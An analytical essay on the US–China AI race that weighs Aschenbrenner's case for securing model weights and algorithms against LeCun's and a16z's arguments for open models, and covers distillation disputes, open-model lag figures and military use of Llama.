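# The open-source case against locking down AI in the US–China race

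## Aschenbrenner's case for guarding AI secrets, and the objection that they have already leaked

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Companies often call these models "open source" even when they withhold the training data and code. Other developers keep the weights of their closed models private and sell access through their own service or a licensed host. Labs also have algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that let them train a better model with the same computing power.

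Since 2024 Americans in the AI industry have argued over whether their country should guard model weights and algorithmic secrets from China the way it guards weapon designs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it should in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a series of essays on where AI is heading. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that secret research falls behind open research. Meta makes Llama, a family of open-weight models, and Fortune (2025) described the Chinese lab DeepSeek as following Meta's lead when it published its own research. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants the world to adopt American open models and has money at stake. *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), its submission on federal science policy, describes the firm as a leading investor in open-source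 AI developers.

### The argument of "Lock Down the Labs"

Aschenbrenner made the security case in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Situational Awareness. The case rests on his claim that a country with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, would dominate any country without it. He defends that claim in another chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail", by comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. He thinks it might even let the leader disarm a nuclear power.

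Much of the case depends on this step. If armed forces need many years to turn better AI into better weapons, stealing a model causes a serious commercial loss and helps a rival, but it does not decide a war.

If this premise is right, the ease of copying a file is alarming, because a thief who copies the weights gets what the owner spent a fortune to make. Aschenbrenner worries most about a theft just before what he calls an intelligence explosion, in which models that can do AI research rapidly build better successors. With a stolen copy of such a model, China could automate its own research even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. He granted that this danger was some years off. A stolen GPT-4, without the recipe behind it, would have done little for China in 2024.

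Aschenbrenner argued that algorithms need the highest level of protection years before weights do. The weights of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at intellectual work, do not exist until a lab has trained it, but he believed that labs were already inventing the methods. He had in mind ways past the "data wall", the point at which labs run short of internet text to train on, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and synthetic data (training material that models generate). Without that protection for algorithms, he predicted, American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a window that closed in June 2026. He argued that work on protecting weights also had to begin at once, because it requires new hardware and redesigned data centres.

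He does not think that private companies can manage this alone. The habits of secretive trading firms would go a long way against ordinary industrial espionage. Against a state that made the theft its top priority they would fail, and here he relies on an unnamed security expert, who estimated that China would probably still get the weights after a complete private crash programme. Only something close to a government project could push the probability into single digits. A government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and call on the expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA). Aschenbrenner defers to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, for a full account of weight security, but he sketches what he expects it to involve:

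- data centres with no connection to outside networks and with physical security like that of a military base, both for training models and for running them
- advances in hardware encryption, and extreme scrutiny of the hardware supply chain
- research staff who work only inside SCIFs, the secure rooms in which the US government handles classified material
- security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and reduced freedom to leave
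- rigid separation of information between teams, and approval by several people before any code runs
- strict limits on outside software, and continual test attacks by the NSA or a similar body.

### What a leaked year is worth

Aschenbrenner puts the trend in algorithmic progress at about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. Each year's new methods therefore let a lab reach the same result with roughly a third of the computing power. Over two years the gain is tenfold, so a Chinese lab that obtained two years of American secrets would gain as much as if it had built a data centre ten times the size. His upper estimate is a factor of 100. That would take four years at the same rate, though he also counts other algorithmic gains and the chance that labs are inventing a wholly new way of training.

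Aschenbrenner compares these figures with the effect of US export controls on AI chips, which he thinks raise the cost of computing for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. A leak of one year's progress would cancel that increase. It would more than offset the controls if, as his footnotes suggest, AI chips account for only 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre, because tripling their price would then only about double the total cost.

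The arithmetic is right, but it gives an upper limit on what a thief gains. The rate of 0.5 describes how fast methods improve, and a thief gains only the improvements he would not have read in a publication or worked out himself. Another doubt is whether he could use stolen methods without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that documents do not convey. Aschenbrenner answers that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training jobs, and that the algorithmic recipe they lack could be explained in an hour-long phone call.

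Security also slows research, and some people object to it for that reason. Aschenbrenner replies that American labs would do better to advance at 90 per cent of their normal speed and keep the results than to advance at full speed and have no lead. In his units, 90 per cent of normal speed over two years yields a gain of 7.9 times instead of 10. American AI would then be somewhat worse than it could have been, but its relative lead over China would be larger. Leaving aside what Chinese labs discover on their own, a 10 per cent slowdown increases the American lead if more than a tenth of American progress would otherwise have leaked. For a 50 per cent slowdown, the share would have to be more than half. Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent is an assumption, not a measurement, so anyone who expects secrecy to slow research more can accept his reasoning and reject his conclusion. He adds that no lab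 will accept the slowdown alone, because it would fall behind its competitors, so all the labs have to accept it together.

Aschenbrenner doubts that the United States would stay ahead just by being quicker if its secrets leaked. In a decade, China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has, and he thinks it could outbuild America in the largest data centres. With equal algorithms, that might be enough for China to win.

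A narrow American win would not satisfy Aschenbrenner, because he wants a lead large enough that some of it can be used up. With a lead of one or two years, the leading country could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe, and could later offer China a settlement from a position of strength. He expects both sides to race and skip precautions if the lead is only one or two months.

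### What he says about open models

Aschenbrenner said little about open-weight models in this argument. In 2024 he called them "pretty good" because labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, so anyone with enough money could copy their methods. Since the leading labs had stopped publishing, he expected closed models to pull far ahead of open ones, and a few American labs to pull far ahead of everyone else, unless their secrets leaked.

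In "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner wrote that Chinese models were often "mere ripoffs" of American open releases. His example was Yi-34B, a Chinese model whose architecture was essentially that of Meta's Llama 2 with a few lines of code changed. In a footnote, he took this as a sign of Chinese dependence on American open source, a dependence that apparently worried China's own leadership.

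Aschenbrenner does not call for a ban on open weights in either chapter. A lab that adopted his measures could not release its best model for download, so his programme does rule out openness for the most capable models. But he directs it at labs that keep their models closed and guard them badly. Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, took a comparable position in July 2026. According to Willison, it wrote that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and it also warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than America's.

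### The fission precedent

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence comes from nuclear physics. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to withhold results on fission so that Nazi Germany could not use them. Enrico Fermi had found that graphite absorbs few neutrons, so it could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to keep the chain reaction going. Fermi lost his temper at the request for secrecy but in the end did not publish. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, also measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans had no American figure to check his against and chose heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls a wrong path that "ultimately doomed" their bomb.

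The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), supports most of this story. He dates Fermi's result to the spring of 1940, while Aschenbrenner dates it to the autumn, and he credits the decisive request to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia University. He is more careful about the consequences, writing only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

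Weart also describes how Szilard's first attempt at secrecy collapsed a year earlier. Physicists in America and Britain had agreed to withhold their results. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, partly because they doubted that everyone else would keep to the pact, and in April 1939 they published an estimate of the number of neutrons each fission releases. German scientists promptly wrote to their government about uranium, and an official research programme followed. This episode supports Aschenbrenner's case better than the graphite story does, because here a publication did alert Germany.

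This episode gives less support to Aschenbrenner's claim that only a government can keep such secrets. American officials told Szilard in April 1940 that the physicists should censor themselves if they saw a need. The physicists did so that summer, through a committee under their colleague Gregory Breit that screened papers before journals printed them. Withholding papers is much easier than stopping spies, though. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, conducted in 2014, the historian says Szilard's campaign had lasting importance because it started a habit of security review, which gradually grew into the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

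Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) cast doubt on Bothe's error itself in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, where they recalculated the wartime measurements with modern values. Bothe did overstate the absorption because he used a wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, but Fermi used the same wrong figure. The two countries differed in the purity of their graphite. The best German graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, a strong neutron absorber, against 1.4 to 3.4 parts in the American graphites. The Americans succeeded after they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. The Germans did learn of the boron, which Wilhelm Hanle detected within months of Bothe's experiment. In its February 1942 review, the army noted the impurities but still judged purer carbon "practically impossible" to make.

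Park and colleagues do not discuss secrecy, but their account implies that if Fermi had published, the Germans would have learned that pure carbon works and still had none. Perhaps they would have searched for it earlier and harder, so Weart's "might conceivably" still holds, but "doomed" probably does not. If the episode has a counterpart in AI, the petroleum coke is more like chips than algorithms.

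### The objection that the secrets are already gone

To support his view of lab security, Aschenbrenner quotes Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of a16z, even though Andreessen champions open source. The passage comes from a March 2024 argument on X with Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019. Khosla had defended OpenAI against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source", and Khosla asked whether Andreessen would open-source the Manhattan Project too.

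Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, reproduces Andreessen's reply of 3 March. Andreessen asked readers to "assume, for discussion," that AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943. In that case, he argued, OpenAI should have rigorous vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. Instead he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", where a spy need only bribe the cleaners to plug USB sticks into laptops. He wrote that he assumed all such American labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night.

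"Lock Down the Labs" quotes Andreessen's post without the words "for discussion" and omits the post he added underneath, "Of course every part of this is absurd." He argued that AI is mathematics, not a bomb, that companies of every size and open-source communities should be free to work on it, and that the state should not nationalise the labs. Confino read the posts as a thought exercise. That seems fair, though Andreessen's reasons address the comparison with the Manhattan Project, and he did not retract his description of the labs. Either way, the original post is weak evidence of actual theft, since Andreessen himself called the penetration an assumption.

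Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, makes the objection in earnest. Speaking at Columbia Business School, he argued that not even the Manhattan Project had kept spies out, and that clamping down on AI research now would only slow American innovation. The firm used the harshest wording in its show notes to an interview, *Ben Horowitz* (2026), where it called secrecy "always a delusion" because many people working at Google and OpenAI are Chinese citizens. The notes cite no leak, and the employees' nationality shows at most that China has people to approach.

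Aschenbrenner had already answered this objection in 2024. Thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, which he thought scandalous, but probably only dozens need the implementation details of any one breakthrough. A lab can vet, separate and watch a few dozen people, even if many more know the general idea. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, made a similar distinction in a September 1945 letter to President Truman, which Wellerstein quotes in his interview with Grace. Bush wrote that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in construction details and manufacturing processes, and that America could not keep scientific knowledge from Russia without also keeping it from most American scientists. His letter gives both sides some support, and it is unclear whether an AI training method is more like a manufacturing process or scientific knowledge. If an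 hour's call can convey the method, as Aschenbrenner says, it is both valuable to steal and hard to contain.

One case Aschenbrenner cites shows how little skill a theft can require. According to a US indictment, a Google employee copied AI code into Apple Notes on his work laptop in 2022 and 2023, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a private account. Google did not notice at the time. Aschenbrenner also reports that Google DeepMind, which he thinks may be the best protected lab, rated its own security in 2024 at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offers some chance against the most capable states. That rating is too old to show how secure the labs are at the end of 2026.

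In July 2026 the White House accused a Chinese AI startup of stealing proprietary technology. According to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026), more than 25 American technology companies, including Meta and a16z, urged Washington that same week not to restrict open-weight models. The accusation against one startup is much narrower than the claim that secrets are downloaded nightly from every lab.

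Some of the complaints concern distillation rather than break-ins. In its July 2026 statement, Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", as Willison notes. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. It requires only access to the finished product, which any customer has, so clearances and SCIFs don't prevent it. Disconnecting the data centres that run the models would stop it, but would also end ordinary online access for everyone.

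The people who argued in 2024 largely agreed that the labs' security was weak. Musk thought a state could easily steal OpenAI's work, and Khosla wanted mandatory government cyber protection for the most advanced AI. IESE's *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other* quotes a post in which Khosla conceded that, if the aim were the fastest possible progress, the work should be shared with as many people as possible. He wanted secrecy to protect the relative lead. Horowitz concludes from the weak security that closed research shuts out American contributors but hardly anyone in Beijing, while Aschenbrenner concludes that the labs must fix their security before they invent more things worth stealing.

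The disagreement is over whether better security would work, and for how long. Horowitz's example shows that a determined state gets the secret eventually. Aschenbrenner can accept that, since he is asking for a lead of one or two years, and by his figures keeping a secret in America for one year is worth a threefold advantage in computing power. His case would be weaker if Andreessen's assumption were literally true and remained true after a serious effort to secure the labs, because China would then learn nothing new from publication. But publication would still give the weights to North Korea and anyone else without an intelligence service as good as China's, and Aschenbrenner counts them among the dangers too.

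## LeCun's argument that open research outpaces secret research

Horowitz objects to lockdown because he doubts American labs can keep a secret. Yann LeCun would object even if they could, because he thinks anyone who stops sharing research slows down. NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* quotes his 19 September 2023 appeal to the Senate Intelligence Committee for the "rapid and free exchange of ideas", along with papers, source code and trained models. He therefore wants to share both of the things Aschenbrenner wants to guard, the methods and the weights.

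When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, LeCun wrote that people who saw China overtaking America were misreading the event. In his view, open models were overtaking closed ones. He gave his reasons at greater length that July, in a conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic that Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) transcribes. They amount to this argument:

1. Good ideas come from many places. Twelve of the 13 people who built the first Llama worked in Paris, and DeepSeek began with a team of 10 to 15 in China.
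2. When researchers publish an idea, others check it, improve it and build on it, so everyone moves faster.
3. If the West closed its research, its ideas would "seep anyway" to rivals after a delay.
4. Meanwhile the West would lose the exchange and make slower progress.
5. Rivals would therefore find it easier to keep up, and the West would be "shooting yourself in the foot".

Thompson suspected a contradiction between LeCun's wanting the West to lead and his willingness to let China study Llama. LeCun replied that China has excellent engineers and would not be far behind even if the West cut it off completely. He thinks that a country should lead by turning shared ideas into products fastest, and that Silicon Valley does this better than China.

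Aschenbrenner asks only for the delay in the third step. LeCun's argument therefore depends on the fourth step, particularly the claim that secrecy harms the West more than it harms China. He did not estimate the harm to either.

There is good evidence that published ideas spread quickly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Kimi K3*, published on Interconnects. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, a more efficient way for a model to handle long texts. The Beijing company Moonshot published its own variant and used it in Kimi K3, its large open-weight model of July 2026. Alibaba adopted a related design for its Qwen models.

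It is less clear that having more contributors produces the biggest advances. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that many of the most notable innovations came from the organisations with the most computing power. It credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models, scaling laws (formulas for how performance improves with size and computing power) and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But Google and OpenAI published their work on the first two, so these examples count against LeCun's belief in small teams more than his belief in publication.

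### Language models and control by a few firms

LeCun also disagrees with Aschenbrenner about where the technology is going. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of text. LeCun considers them useful but thinks they won't lead to human-level AI, because they don't understand the physical world, lack lasting memory, and can't really reason or plan. He prefers an architecture called JEPA, which learns from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next, ignoring unpredictable details. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarises an interview in which he repeated his warning about language models.

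One of LeCun's reasons is weaker now than when he gave it. He told Thompson that a language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each word, however hard the question is. That is roughly true, but a reasoning model writes more before it answers a hard question, so it spends more computation on the answer as a whole.

If LeCun is right about the dead end, a stolen language model could not start the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner fears, and there is much less to guard. But in his 2026 keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun said that language models can invent things "a little bit" in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. He thinks AI can improve itself in hardly any other domain. This exception is large, because much AI research consists of writing code and running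 experiments that produce a score. Aschenbrenner's scenario needs models that can do AI research, which doesn't require physical skills such as loading a dishwasher.

LeCun and Aschenbrenner also disagree about who should control AI. Aschenbrenner would consider an American monopoly on the best AI a success, while LeCun would consider it a failure. LeCun expects AI assistants to supply nearly all the information people see. He thinks democracy and cultural diversity will be in danger if a handful of American and Chinese companies own those assistants, so he wants people to be able to choose between assistants as they do between newspapers.

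It is unclear whether LeCun has answered Aschenbrenner directly. His exchange with Thompson was about the same policy, but neither man mentioned *Situational Awareness* in it.

### Project Tapestry

LeCun's alternative is Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and companies would train one shared model without handing over their data. They would exchange only the model's weights. LeCun started the project with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI, after he failed to interest Meta's leaders in the idea.

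Engineers call the general technique federated learning. In its simplest form, every participant starts with the same weights and trains a copy on its own data in its own data centre. The participants then send their changed weights to a coordinator, which averages them, and everyone continues training from the average. After many rounds, the model has learned from every archive without any archive leaving its country. Anyone can then adapt the finished model to a particular language or population.

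LeCun believes such a model could outperform proprietary ones because it would learn from material that no single company can get. But the engineering is hard. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each participant training a model of that size would have to send 5.6 terabytes per round, unless engineers compressed the updates. Models also memorise parts of their training text, so some private material could leave the country inside the weights.

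Tapestry held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026, with participants from the EU, Britain, India, Japan and several other countries, and from chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD. LeCun hopes to have it in production by early 2027. It has not produced a model, so it is not yet evidence that open collaboration is faster.

### Overall speed and relative lead

LeCun talks mostly about how fast AI advances, while Aschenbrenner talks mostly about how far America is ahead. Openness can speed up progress and shrink America's lead at the same time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that America and China start level. If both publish, America makes 12 points of progress a year and China makes 10. If America keeps its research secret, it makes 9, while China makes 5 if the secrets hold and 8 if they leak.

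| After two years | America | China | American lead | China's lag in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both publish | 24 | 20 | 4 points | 4 months |
| America keeps its secrets | 18 | 10 | 8 points | 11 months |
| America's secrets leak | 18 | 16 | 2 points | 3 months |

If the secrets hold, secrecy leaves both countries with worse AI, as LeCun expects, but doubles the American lead, as Aschenbrenner wants. If they leak, secrecy shrinks the American lead, as LeCun expects, because it sets America back six points and China only four.

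The result also depends on how much secrecy slows America. In the example, the slowdown is a quarter, but Aschenbrenner assumed a tenth. With his figure, America would reach 21.6 points, and even if its secrets leaked, it would lead by 5.6 points, more than under openness. So LeCun has to show both that secrets leak badly and that secrecy slows America substantially.

Openness might not increase the overall speed of AI progress. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and personally supports open models, calls them "inherently decelerationist". Cheap open models reduce the closed labs' profits and valuations, which leaves less money for training the next generation. Lambert, who quotes him, agrees that open models slow progress but doubts that the effect is large. He also thinks that they speed up diffusion, the spread of AI into use, which is different from progress at the frontier.

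### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model. The company started with its own V3 model and gave it mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check. It rewarded correct answers, and the model learned to write out long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek then used R1's solutions to train smaller models built from Llama and Qwen. It did not release the training data.

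LeCun describes a two-way exchange in which DeepSeek learned from Llama and the whole history of AI research, and his colleagues then picked up tricks from DeepSeek and Qwen.

R1 is poor evidence that open research moves faster, though, because it followed a closed model. OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 without publishing the method. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, says R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier when it was released, exactly the time since that preview. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) likewise describes R1 as close to the leading closed models of the time. LeCun overstated the case when he said open models were overtaking closed ones. The episode better supports his claim that secrets don't last, since a Chinese lab matched an unpublished advance in a little over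 four months.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when an open model with the same score had its weights released. He uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, because the tests in the firm's better-known Intelligence Index change between versions. By this count Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind at its release in 2024, so the best open models are about as close now as they were then. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind.

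The gap between the countries is slightly smaller than the gap between open and closed models. Moonshot was already selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 12 days before it released the weights. Measured to that date, the Chinese lab was 52 days behind.

Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer lags. Using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months in 2026, a gap in ability about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used the Intelligence Index to calculate a lag of nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and two to three and a half months for the best open models by mid-2026.

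The gap in points between open and closed models changes with each release. In October, Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro at 55 and the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. By early December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A reader who saw only the October scores would conclude that open models had nearly caught up.

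Benchmarks probably also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot admitted K3 had a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with its closed rivals. All these comparisons leave out models that the closed labs have not released, which are the ones Aschenbrenner most wants to guard.

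His forecast that open models would fall far behind was wrong for public models. But closed models still reach each level first, so the figures do not support LeCun's stronger claim that openness wins.

LeCun's best reply would be that the contest is unequal, since Lambert writes that Chinese labs have raised orders of magnitude less capital than their American rivals. Moonshot reports that K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, its model of a year earlier. Aschenbrenner puts the trend in algorithmic progress at a factor of 3.2 a year, so a Chinese lab that draws on published research and its own ideas seems to achieve most of that rate. But Lambert also says that following costs less than leading, and some of Moonshot's efficiency may come from knowing what already works.

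### Distillation and the accusation over Kimi K3

Some of an open model's ability may also come directly from a closed one, through distillation. In the original 2015 technique, a student model learns to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to each possible next word. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so labs now train the student on the teacher's written answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes this as a form of synthetic data, which practically every lab uses.

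In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek had about 150,000 of these exchanges, which Lambert considers negligible, and Moonshot had 3.4 million. He guesses that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, or word fragments, which would give Moonshot 34 to 85 billion tokens. His own team had trained its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens of comparable material, so Moonshot's share was enough to help.

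Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that the startup had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, he described an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* notes that he published no evidence. The administration defended open-weight models in the same week, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports, so it was not attacking openness as such.

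In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) states that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3, and that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

Moonshot denies this. A company executive attributed K3's improvement to original work on its architecture, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American charges baseless and said that many American companies distil Chinese models. At least one American lab has done so. Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model, according to the venture firm Sequoia's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, though it could do so legally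 because Moonshot had released K2.5 openly.

The timing is the main reason to doubt that Fable 5 mattered much. By Raschka's dates, it became available around 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, concludes that it probably had no impact. He says labs use a teacher's answers mainly near the start of post-training, to give the student a first pattern of reasoning. The student then has to learn from its own attempts during a long stage of reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and Fable is expensive to use in bulk. Five weeks would have been enough to add some Fable data late in training, so "no impact" may be too strong, but it was not enough to build K3 around Fable.

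An error also weakens the agencies' advisory. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Both models came out after that period, and R1 appeared in January 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the list, but the advisory does not say so.

None of this rules out distillation by the Chinese labs, and Lambert himself thinks it is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. It is unclear how much distillation contributes. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that it helps a model begin to reason but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Moonshot improved its model with K3.1 Pro even though American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation after K3. 佘 takes this as a counterexample to the view that Chinese models depend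 on copying. But it is only one model, and Moonshot may have used data it had collected earlier or found a way around the defences.

The more distillation helps open models, the less the small gap between open and closed models supports LeCun's argument. Part of what looks like the productivity of open research would be the work of closed labs, and if those labs slowed down, the open ones would too. But distillation also supports his view that ideas seep out, because rivals can learn from the answers a lab sells even if it keeps its weights and methods secret.

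## Meta's decision to let the US military use Llama

LeCun defends openness because he thinks it helps AI researchers everywhere. On 4 November 2024 Meta, then his employer, announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and presented openness as an American interest. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the reasons in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* and named 14 partner companies, including the arms maker Lockheed Martin and the data firm Palantir.

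Llama's terms had ruled out military use. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* lists "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" among prohibited activities that could kill or injure people. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which covered the newest version that November, makes the use policy part of the contract.

Meta kept its public ban on military use but gave permission to chosen users. NDTV reported that Meta also gave permission to similar agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes partnership. Meta has no say in what the approved agencies do with the model. Everyone else still needs Meta's consent for military use, since the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the ban.

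### Clegg's argument for an American standard

Most of the uses Clegg named were far from combat. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Scale AI's work was the closest to combat, as it was adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

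Clegg's larger argument is that a global open standard for AI models will emerge, as happened with the operating systems Linux and Android. He expects this whether or not the United States takes part, and he expects the standard to become part of infrastructure, manufacturing and finance. China is investing heavily in open models, so he wants America to make sure the standard is American, and he thinks government use of Llama will help establish it.

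Clegg's argument is mainly about diffusion. He adds that open models improve faster because thousands of outside developers work on them, but those improvements help Chinese developers too.

The comparison with operating systems also holds only partly. A program written for Android won't run on an iPhone until someone rewrites much of it, which ties developers to the system they started with. Language models take and return text, so a developer can often replace one with another after changing a few settings and repeating some tests. A country that leads in adoption could therefore lose its position quickly.

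In *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Meyer (2024) thought Clegg was also defending Meta's use of the term "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the term's definition, does not accept Llama as open source because Meta withholds the training data and restricts how people may use the model. One of those restrictions is the ban on military use, and Linux has no similar ban.

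### ChatBIT and the limits of a licence

Three days before Clegg's post, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces were already using Llama. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, described a paper by six researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters by training it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They meant the resulting model, ChatBIT, to gather intelligence and answer military questions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

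Pomfret and Pang call the model Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also cites Meta's paper from that month, so the researchers probably used the first Llama. Either version was more than a year old when the story appeared.

According to Reuters, ChatBIT outperformed models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. The result is less impressive in Cheung's account, where the rival was Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built on the same Llama model, and the 90 per cent was a contested estimate of Vicuna's general ability. ChatBIT beat it on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much a model's wording overlaps with a reference answer. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue will tend to use the expected military vocabulary, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it reasons.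 Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities, and the researchers did not say whether it had entered service.

Cheung found other military projects. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence conglomerate, used Llama 2 to choose the general settings for jamming an enemy's radar while a second AI system made rapid adjustments. In their own simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 per cent. A research institute of the arms maker NORINCO studied using Llama 2 to direct simulated forces in exercises.

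Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it could do little about it. Its licence lets it terminate the rights of users who break the rules, requires them to then delete the model, and sends disputes to California courts, but these terms pose little threat to a Chinese military institute. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the company can't see what people do with a model once they have downloaded it. Meta may therefore never learn of a breach unless the user publishes a paper.

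A licence binds only those who respect it or fear the consequences of breaking it. Before November 2024, Llama's ban on military use therefore held back law-abiding American contractors, while PLA researchers ignored it. Meta's exception lifted the ban for American military use but did nothing to stop Chinese use. Meyer doubts that Meta was reacting to the Reuters story, since it could hardly have arranged so many partnerships in a few days.

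Critics concluded that Meta had armed a US rival. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, called for export controls on American AI. Cheung argues that adaptations of Llama are improving China's defence capabilities, and he dismisses the licence restrictions as "paper tigers". RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also warned that Meta would struggle to enforce its ban.

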